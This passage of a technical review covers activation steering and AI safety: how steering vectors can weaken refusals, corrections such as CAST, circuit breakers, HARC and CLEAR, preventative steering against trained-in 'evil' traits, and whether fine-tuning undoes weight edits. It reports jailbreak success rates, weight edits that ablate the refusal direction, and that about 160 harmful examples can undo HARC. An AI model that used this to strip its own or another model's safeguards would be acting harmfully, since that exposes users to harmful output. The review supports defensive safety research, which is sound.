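*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), the follow-up to the audit, suggests that correcting the steering vector can prevent most of this weakening. Li and Kasneci use an optimiser to find which direction to remove from the vector, instead of assuming that it is the known refusal direction. They remove it as directional ablation removes a direction from an activation, then rescale the vector to its original length. The optimiser looks for the direction whose removal best preserves the probability of refusal words such as "cannot" when the steered model receives harmful requests. The corrected vector must also steer much as the original did and must not make refusals of harmless requests more likely. Whenever a candidate breaks one of these limits, the optimiser gives that limit more weight. They call the method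 CAST, but it is unrelated to conditional activation steering, which has the same acronym.

The experiments tested three models with vectors for three behaviours: corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over plain requests and six kinds of attack.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
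|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Some combinations of vector and attack did more harm than the averages indicate. The most harmful one brought Llama to 51.2%, and the correction reduced the worst case to 8.3%. It also worked against three automated attacks that were not used in the optimisation. The corrected vectors kept 88% of the intended effect in the larger Qwen and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. On XSTest, false refusals rose at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

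The limits were essential. Removing both for one behaviour in Llama made attacks succeed slightly less often than they did without steering, but it raised false refusals by 50 points.

The optimiser used only the first four tokens of each answer to a harmful request, yet the correction reduced harmful content in whole answers. This is fairly good evidence that the opening words influence how harmful the rest of the answer is. The corrected vectors also made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering, so the method seems to do more than cancel a side effect. Part of its benefit may come from making the models more likely to refuse.

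### Steering against over-refusal

The strongest evidence that careful steering can leave ordinary refusals intact comes from *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026). Goyal and Daumé steered four chat models to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, and compared five ways of building the steering vector.

They also compared steering with and without a constraint to protect refusals. For most methods, they applied the constraint by adding properly refused harmful requests to the examples of behaviour the vector should encourage. The fifth method always includes a constraint. It computes one direction for false refusals and another for justified refusals, then removes some or all of their overlap from the false-refusal direction.

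As intended, steering made the models answer more of the harmless questions. With the constrained difference-in-means vector, they answered between 81% and 100%, compared with between 63% and 84% without steering. Steering also mostly preserved fluency, general knowledge and mathematical ability. The exception was a trained vector that cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%.

The table shows safety scores for the difference-in-means vector. A score of 1 means a classifier found no harmful answers. The researchers created the disguised requests by combining 100 harmful requests with 25 known attack prompts.

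| Model | Requests | No steering | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Disguised | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Disguised | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Plain | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Disguised | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Plain | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
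| Gemma-2-2B | Disguised | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Steering changed safety little on plain requests, though safety improved in Gemma. It lowered safety on disguised requests in every model, by almost the same amount with or without the constraint. The other methods followed the same pattern, with constrained steering lowering the safety score on disguised requests by 0.05 to 0.30.

The constraint may have added little because Goyal and Daumé III also chose the steering strength and position to maximise compliance with harmless questions minus compliance with harmful ones. They apparently did this both with and without the constraint, so even the unconstrained vectors had some protection for plain refusals. Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector had a similar purpose but did far more damage on plain requests. The models differ, but the way Goyal and Daumé III chose strength and position is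 a likely reason. They also steered at only one layer and token position.

None of this protected against disguised harmful requests, because neither the constraint nor the choice of settings included any. Goyal and Daumé III found that the activations of disguised requests lie close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless questions will also make it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. They suggest tuning on attack prompts as well, but warn that this may not carry over to new attacks. Li and Kasneci's correction did carry over to three new attacks, though they did not test it on vectors meant to reduce over-refusal.

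### Does a direction stand for a concept?

Much of the reasoning about steering assumes that a direction in activation space represents a concept. If so, removing the refusal direction from a vector should remove the vector's effect on refusal. Hewitt tested two parts of this idea, which he takes from a 2024 note by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic: that a longer vector means more of the same concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

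Hewitt found exceptions in ordinary language models to both the assumption that a vector's length only sets the intensity of a behaviour and the assumption that adding two vectors combines their effects. One of his vectors steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, instead of producing four degrees of one task, such as writing with negative sentiment. He also found two vectors whose sum steers towards an unrelated task.

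A small example shows how a network can do this. Suppose three neurons read the same direction and their combined effect on some word is

$$f(\alpha) = \max(0, \alpha - 1) - 2\max(0, \alpha - 2) + \max(0, \alpha - 3)$$

The effect is zero up to a strength of 1, rises to its peak at 2, falls back to zero at 3 and stays there. Another three neurons could promote a different word between strengths of 4 and 6. Real models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a trained vector could use many such patterns.

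Hewitt's experiments show that such vectors exist, but not that they are common. One objection is that they may be unnatural because he searched for them. He replies, fairly, that an average of activations is also a strange object. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly. The audit provides some evidence that ordinary vectors often do, since reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on safety.

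When Li and Kasneci steered Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers became more common under most kinds of attack, whether they added the vectors at full strength or subtracted them. But these figures are averages over three behaviours, and a rate that starts near zero has little room to fall. The same pattern could therefore appear if some vectors increased harmful answers only when added and others only when subtracted.

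Additive steering can work even if concepts are not directions in general, because almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance. In the example above, the effect grows steadily between strengths of 1 and 2. An operator who tested only those strengths would conclude that more steering gives more of the effect, which is true only between them. Li and Kasneci rely on this local linearity when they train their correction at low strengths. A large push is less predictable partly because steering changes the length of an activation as well as its direction, as *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* points out.

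### Checks before deploying a vector

Early advice on side effects focused on general ability. In 2024, *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* recommended testing steered models on small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring perplexity on high-quality text. Those checks are still worthwhile, but the steered models in the audit and the Maryland study would mostly have passed them.

An operator can rule out poor vectors early with two measurements that take little compute. The first is whether the activation differences between the training pairs point in similar directions, which predicts how well the vector will steer, according to *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The second is the vector's overlap with the refusal direction. An overlap that pushes the model away from refusal is a warning sign, but a small overlap doesn't show that the vector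 is safe, since random directions also did harm.

The main check is to give the model the same harmful requests with and without steering, in both plain and disguised wording. Some attacks should be ones nobody used to build or tune the vector, and at least one attacker should adapt to the steered model. The test must also be large enough to detect a small rise in failures. If the unsteered model fails on 1% of requests, an operator needs about 2,300 requests with steering and 2,300 without for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. A set of 100 requests would be enough to detect a failure as severe as the one in Llama 3, but not a rise from 1% to 2%.

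Harmless requests need the same comparison, because steering can also make answers to them worse. *PatchBench* (2026) includes always-on refusal steering as a control method and reports that it noticeably degraded answers to harmless prompts, even at a strength chosen to limit the loss of quality. All these tests should also include random vectors of the same length for comparison.

Operators should run safety tests on the exact configuration they will deploy, including any combination of vectors. If a conditional method varies the steering strength from token to token, the tests should cover the whole range of strengths, not just the highest. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes.

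If a vector fails, the operator can try to repair it before discarding it. Xiong and colleagues had some early success including harmful prompts in the data used to build the vector, and Li and Kasneci's correction is a more thorough option. Because a repaired vector is a new vector, the operator has to repeat the same tests.

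## Can the effect of steering be trained into the model?

Training can build much of the effect of steering into a model's weights, so the finished model needs no added vector. In tests on open-weight models, some of these training methods cut harmful answers by three-quarters or more with little loss of other abilities. But the gains vary a lot between models, and later fine-tuning can undo them.

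### Why put steering into the weights?

Steering at run time requires software that edits activations, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the steering out. If the effect is trained into the weights instead, it comes with the model and works with standard software. This training might also reduce the harmful capabilities that ordinary safety fine-tuning leaves in place.

The simplest way to put steering into the weights needs no training. A matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream turns its input $z$ into $Wz$. To stop it writing along a direction $d$ of length 1, an operator replaces it with

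$$W' = W - a\,d\,d^{\top} W$$

At $a = 1$ this removes the direction completely, and a smaller $a$ only weakens it. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the direction, but only where the matrix's output already has a component along it.

*Rank-one safety injection*, described in *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), adds a push towards refusal instead:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{\top}$$

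$\hat{s}$ is the safety direction and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$. The push along $\hat{s}$ is therefore $\alpha$ times the average entry of the matrix's normal output, so it varies with the input and would reverse if that average were negative. The paper reports that the models refused more harmful prompts and still complied with most harmless ones. These edits apply to every prompt, as always-on steering does. Training gives a developer more control over what changes and what stays the same.

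### Adding the bad trait during training

Preventative steering is meant to stop new training data from teaching a model a bad trait. Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic. The developer uses a steering vector to push the model towards the bad trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the model can fit the data while learning less of the trait in its weights.

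Suppose a model starts at 1 on some trait and the new data show a level of 3. Ordinary training raises the model to 3. If a vector adds 2 during training, the model already matches the data, so its level without the vector stays at 1. If the vector adds 4, the model starts at 5 and training lowers it to 3. When the developer then removes the vector, the model drops to −1, below its original level of 1.

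In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested the method mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a trait they call "evil". To build the vector, they prompted a model to give evil and non-evil answers, checked the answers with a language model, and took the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an operator can automate all of this from a short description of the trait. Grant and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on strongly evil answers while adding the vector to every token at layer 20. A language model scored the trained model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

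The model scored 91.7 without protection, and 63.3, 33.3 and 2.8 with the vector at strengths of 1, 2 and 9. On milder training data, a strength of 2 cut the score from 34.3 to 1.3. Random vectors and a vector for flattery, scaled to the same length, gave almost no protection.

Preventative steering can also block things the developer wants the model to learn. When the researchers put all the evil answers in capital letters, the model trained without steering wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. This fell to 50.8% at a steering strength of 2, and strengths of 3 or more blocked the habit almost entirely. A developer who wanted the model to learn the capitals but not the evil behavior would have to accept some evil behavior and only partial use of capitals.

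The researchers compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt asking for the bad trait during training and leaves it out afterwards. The two gave similar protection at the chosen settings. But when the researchers took a model that was already evil and trained it on more evil data, preventative steering left its score 61 points lower than an unprotected model's, while inoculation prompting left it less than 1 point lower. The example above suggests that this is because a strong enough vector makes training push against the trait, which can remove some of what was there before.

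Measurements during training support this explanation. Training pushed the activations towards evil without the vector and away from evil with it. The researchers also reversed that part of the training signal without adding any vector, and after one pass through the data the model scored 0.5 instead of 90.0. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because deleting that part of the signal during preventative steering weakened the protection without removing it, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2.

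Preventative steering works better for some traits and models than for others. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for made-up facts only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was still 55.8, compared with 0.9 under inoculation prompting. Checking the direction of the training signal beforehand can predict some failures, but not all.

### Preventing a model from learning hate speech

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to detoxification. They trained a model on hateful text in capital letters and wanted it to learn only the capitals. Inoculation prompting failed because a safety-trained model refuses to write hate speech on request, and a prompt that doesn't bring out the trait gives little protection. Preventative steering worked, and so did their own method, in which the developer first trains a LoRA adapter to produce the bad trait, keeps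 it attached and frozen while training a second adapter on the task, and then removes the first.

Across nine experiments with different traits, the basic version suppressed bad traits more strongly than preventative steering but kept less of the wanted behaviour. Versions that learned how strongly to apply the adapter kept more of that behaviour. The margins of error were wide, so the average ranking is uncertain.

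A model can also score low on standard tests for a bad trait yet show it in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this after inoculation prompting, after diluting the bad data with harmless data, and after later fine-tuning on good answers. It did not study preventative steering, but Grant and colleagues found that each of their two defences left some evil behind, most of which disappeared when they changed the system prompt from the one used in training. The remaining evil therefore depended on context too, so testing a protected model takes more than one system prompt.

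### Steering after the damage is done

Preventative steering has to be in place before the bad training starts. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) instead steers models at run time, after training has gone wrong. Syed fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on the insecure code that Betley and colleagues had used to produce emergent misalignment. The steering vector was the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the original model's, both measured on the same 115 prompts unrelated to code. Syed subtracted this vector at the last layer and counted the answers that still contained code or references to insecure programming.

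| Model | Original | After insecure code | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 of 115 | 70 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 4 | 55 | 17 |

The reductions are 21 to 51 answers across 115 prompts, or 18 to 44 percentage points, though Syed describes them as 21 to 51 points. The count is also a poor measure of harm, because it treats a polite answer with a stray line of code as a failure but not a hostile answer without code.

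The vector contains everything fine-tuning changed on average, so subtracting it may just move the model back towards its original state. To check whether the insecure code mattered, Syed also trained a model on secure code, and the resulting direction had no measurable effect. This supports the view that the effect depends on the insecure code, although an effect of exactly zero is surprising because almost any fine-tuning shifts activations a little. Random vectors changed very few answers in three of the models, and Gemma's result was less clear.

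Syed also tried converting a vector from one model for use in another. This removed up to 46 of the unwanted answers, but random directions did about as well, so the converted vectors were probably just disrupting the model. This gives developers little reason to expect that they can compute one correction and reuse it across model families.

### Teaching a model to imitate its steered version

A model can also learn from a steered copy of itself. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the 2025 steering method of the same name, uses such a copy as a teacher. It adds a refusal direction to every token in the copy, which then refuses every request, even harmless ones. Training then changes the weights of the ordinary model, the student, so that its word choices on harmful requests become more like the teacher's.

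Imitating every word of such a teacher would damage the student, so the researchers limit the imitation to 50 tokens. They choose the tokens whose probabilities steering raises most consistently while the teacher refuses harmless requests. The student then writes its own answers to 100 harmful requests. At each position, the loss compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for only those 50 tokens.

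The method cut Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of harmful answers on seven sets of harmful requests from 4.59% to 1.48%, while its average score on five ability tests was almost unchanged. Llama-3-8B's rate fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. The main tests did not measure over-refusal, an important gap because the teacher refuses everything. Training on a small set of refusal words may also leave the model's harmful capabilities largely intact.

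### Circuit breakers

Other methods try to change how the model processes harmful material. The best-known early example is the circuit breaker, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed to interrupt a model while it writes a harmful answer. Its loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(x_s, x'_s)\big) + c_r\,\lVert x_r - x'_r \rVert$$

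Here $x_s$ and $x_r$ are the original model's activations on harmful and ordinary text, and $x'_s$ and $x'_r$ are the corresponding activations of the model being trained. The first term is large when the new activations on harmful text point the same way as the original ones, and falls to zero when they are at right angles. After training, the later layers no longer receive the activations that used to lead to a harmful answer, and the model often produces a refusal or nonsense. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

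The training data consist of harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them. This should help against disguised requests, because many disguises lead to similar answers. It also deals with shallow safety training, since the model learns to stop in the middle of an answer. When testers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied in 84.9% of cases and the new version in 3.3%. The average success rate of attacks across all the tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and scores on general ability tests hardly changed.

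Later tests of circuit breakers were less favourable. Chua and colleagues trained them into two models as a comparison for their own method, HARC, and tried four kinds of attack. The attacks' success rate fell from 43.0% to 12.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 63.2% to 50.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zou and colleagues had written of removing a model's ability to produce harmful output, but attacks could still elicit much of that ability in Qwen.

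### Linking harmfulness to refusal

HARC is a fine-tuning method that Chua and colleagues designed after finding that tricks can weaken a model's harmfulness signal, its refusal signal or both. Training pushes both signals up whenever a request is harmful, so that a model which registers harm also refuses. For a harmful request, the main loss is

$$L_h = \max(0,\ m - p_{\mathrm{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

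where $p_{\mathrm{harm}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, and $m$ is a target. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and a role-play prompt gives 0.6 for harmfulness but only 0.1 for refusal. The loss is then 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. For a harmless request, the loss penalises any positive value of either signal.

Training applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because some disguised requests look harmful only once the model starts to respond. Another term rewards the model for writing refusals to harmful requests, and a fourth keeps the model's word probabilities on harmless requests close to those of the original model. The coupling losses apply only to the two to four layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions are most distinct. The researchers recompute the directions every 200 steps because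 training gradually changes them.

The formula raises each signal separately on the same examples, and nothing in it ties one to the other. But after training, the two directions were much more alike in the chosen layers and later layers, so the signals did become linked.

The table shows the average success rate of the four kinds of attack and the share of XSTest's safe questions that each model refused.

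| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks | Llama, safe questions refused | Qwen2.5-7B, attacks | Qwen, safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
| HARC with DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 26.0% | 5.7% |

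HARC best balances safety with usefulness here. It cut successful attacks by nearly four-fifths in both models and reduced over-refusal on XSTest, while the average score on five ability tests stayed about the same. Llama did slightly worse on another over-refusal test. Compared with HARC alone, adding DPO made Llama more resistant to attacks but Qwen more vulnerable.

Supervised fine-tuning is a useful comparison because it used the same examples as HARC. However, it also lacked the term that protects harmless answers, so some of HARC's advantage on over-refusal may come from that term rather than from linking the two directions.

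HARC was weakest against requests disguised as programming tasks, whose success rate in Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. These requests hardly activate either direction, so training has little to strengthen. HARC did better on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where the success rate of the same attack fell from 68.8% to 24.2% and the other attacks almost never worked. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attackers who know how it works.

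### An adapter that switches on by degrees

HARC's changes are always present. *CLEAR* (2026) instead trains a safety adapter and a gate that decides how much of it to use. For each adapted matrix, the model computes

$$h' = (W + g\,\Delta W)\,h$$

where $h$ is the matrix's input, $\Delta W$ is the adapter's change to the weights and $g$ is a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the model is the original one, and at 1 the adapter has its full effect. The gate is a small network (the paper lists one with about 664,000 parameters) that reads the prompt's activations at three layers.

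The adapter learns only from harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The gate learns from labelled harmful and harmless prompts, with extra weight on the misleading ones. A further loss penalises the gate when it doesn't score a harmful prompt clearly higher than a harmless one. The gate's score scales the adapter's change, so a harmless prompt with a score of 0.4 would receive 40% of that change.

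These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the same training data for every method.

| Training | HarmBench attacks | Safe XSTest questions refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Adapter always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |

All three kinds of training nearly eliminated harmful answers, so the gate's benefit is in the abilities it preserved. CLEAR scored 7.1 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K math problems. But it lost as much on MMLU as the other methods, which suggests that the gate was partly open for exam questions. On Gemma-2-2B, CLEAR refused 9.6% of the safe questions, more than either alternative. On Qwen2.5-7B, its GSM8K and MMLU scores didn't fall.

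The paper also tested a version of Llama-3-8B that appears to be Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker model. Attacks succeeded against it 15.5% of the time, more often than against CLEAR, but it kept its mathematics and MMLU scores better than CLEAR did.

CLEAR still needs special software, because the model reads each prompt twice, first to set the gate and then with the adapter at the chosen strength. The gate stays fixed for the whole answer, so it can miss harm that appears only as the model writes. The original weights also stay frozen, so any harmful capability remains when the gate is closed.

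### Does the effect survive later training?

Steering built into the weights is useful only if it survives the next round of fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit weakened or removed the refusal direction, and another strengthened a direction for short answers. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data, using supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset in one round and RLHF on conversations in a separate round. The table shows averages over the five models.

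| Measure | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought back most of the refusals, even though only about one training example in 1,000 was a refusal. The edit for short answers mostly lasted, though not in every model, and the dataset had few examples that directly opposed short answers. In SOLAR-10.7B, both edits lost all their effect. The RLHF round used different data and fewer steps, so the table doesn't show that RLHF generally preserves edits better than supervised fine-tuning.

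Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of any edit, even where the behaviour had returned completely. The models' refusals must have come to depend on something other than the edited direction, although the researchers did not trace what. An earlier workshop version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, reached the same conclusion. An operator therefore can't check whether steering still works by looking for the edit in the weights. Reapplying the edit may not help either if the behaviour no longer depends on that direction, but Glass and colleagues did not test this.

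The experiment is indirect evidence about detoxification, because its safety-related edit made models less safe and training on ordinary data then restored their safety. A detoxified model could similarly become toxic again if it were trained on new data containing some abuse, such as forum posts or customer chats. Refusal may have returned so easily because the models had already learned it well. Language models also learn a lot of abusive language in pretraining, so toxicity might return just as easily.

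Chua and colleagues found that an attacker with access to the weights could undo HARC by training on about 160 harmful examples. They think its narrow changes, which help preserve the model's other abilities, also make it easier to reverse. Training safety into an open model's weights therefore protects against users who would leave out a steering vector, but not against those willing to do a little training of their own.

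A company that runs its own model has less reason to put steering into the weights. Glass and colleagues recommend run-time steering where the software allows it, because the operator can compute a new vector after each round of fine-tuning.
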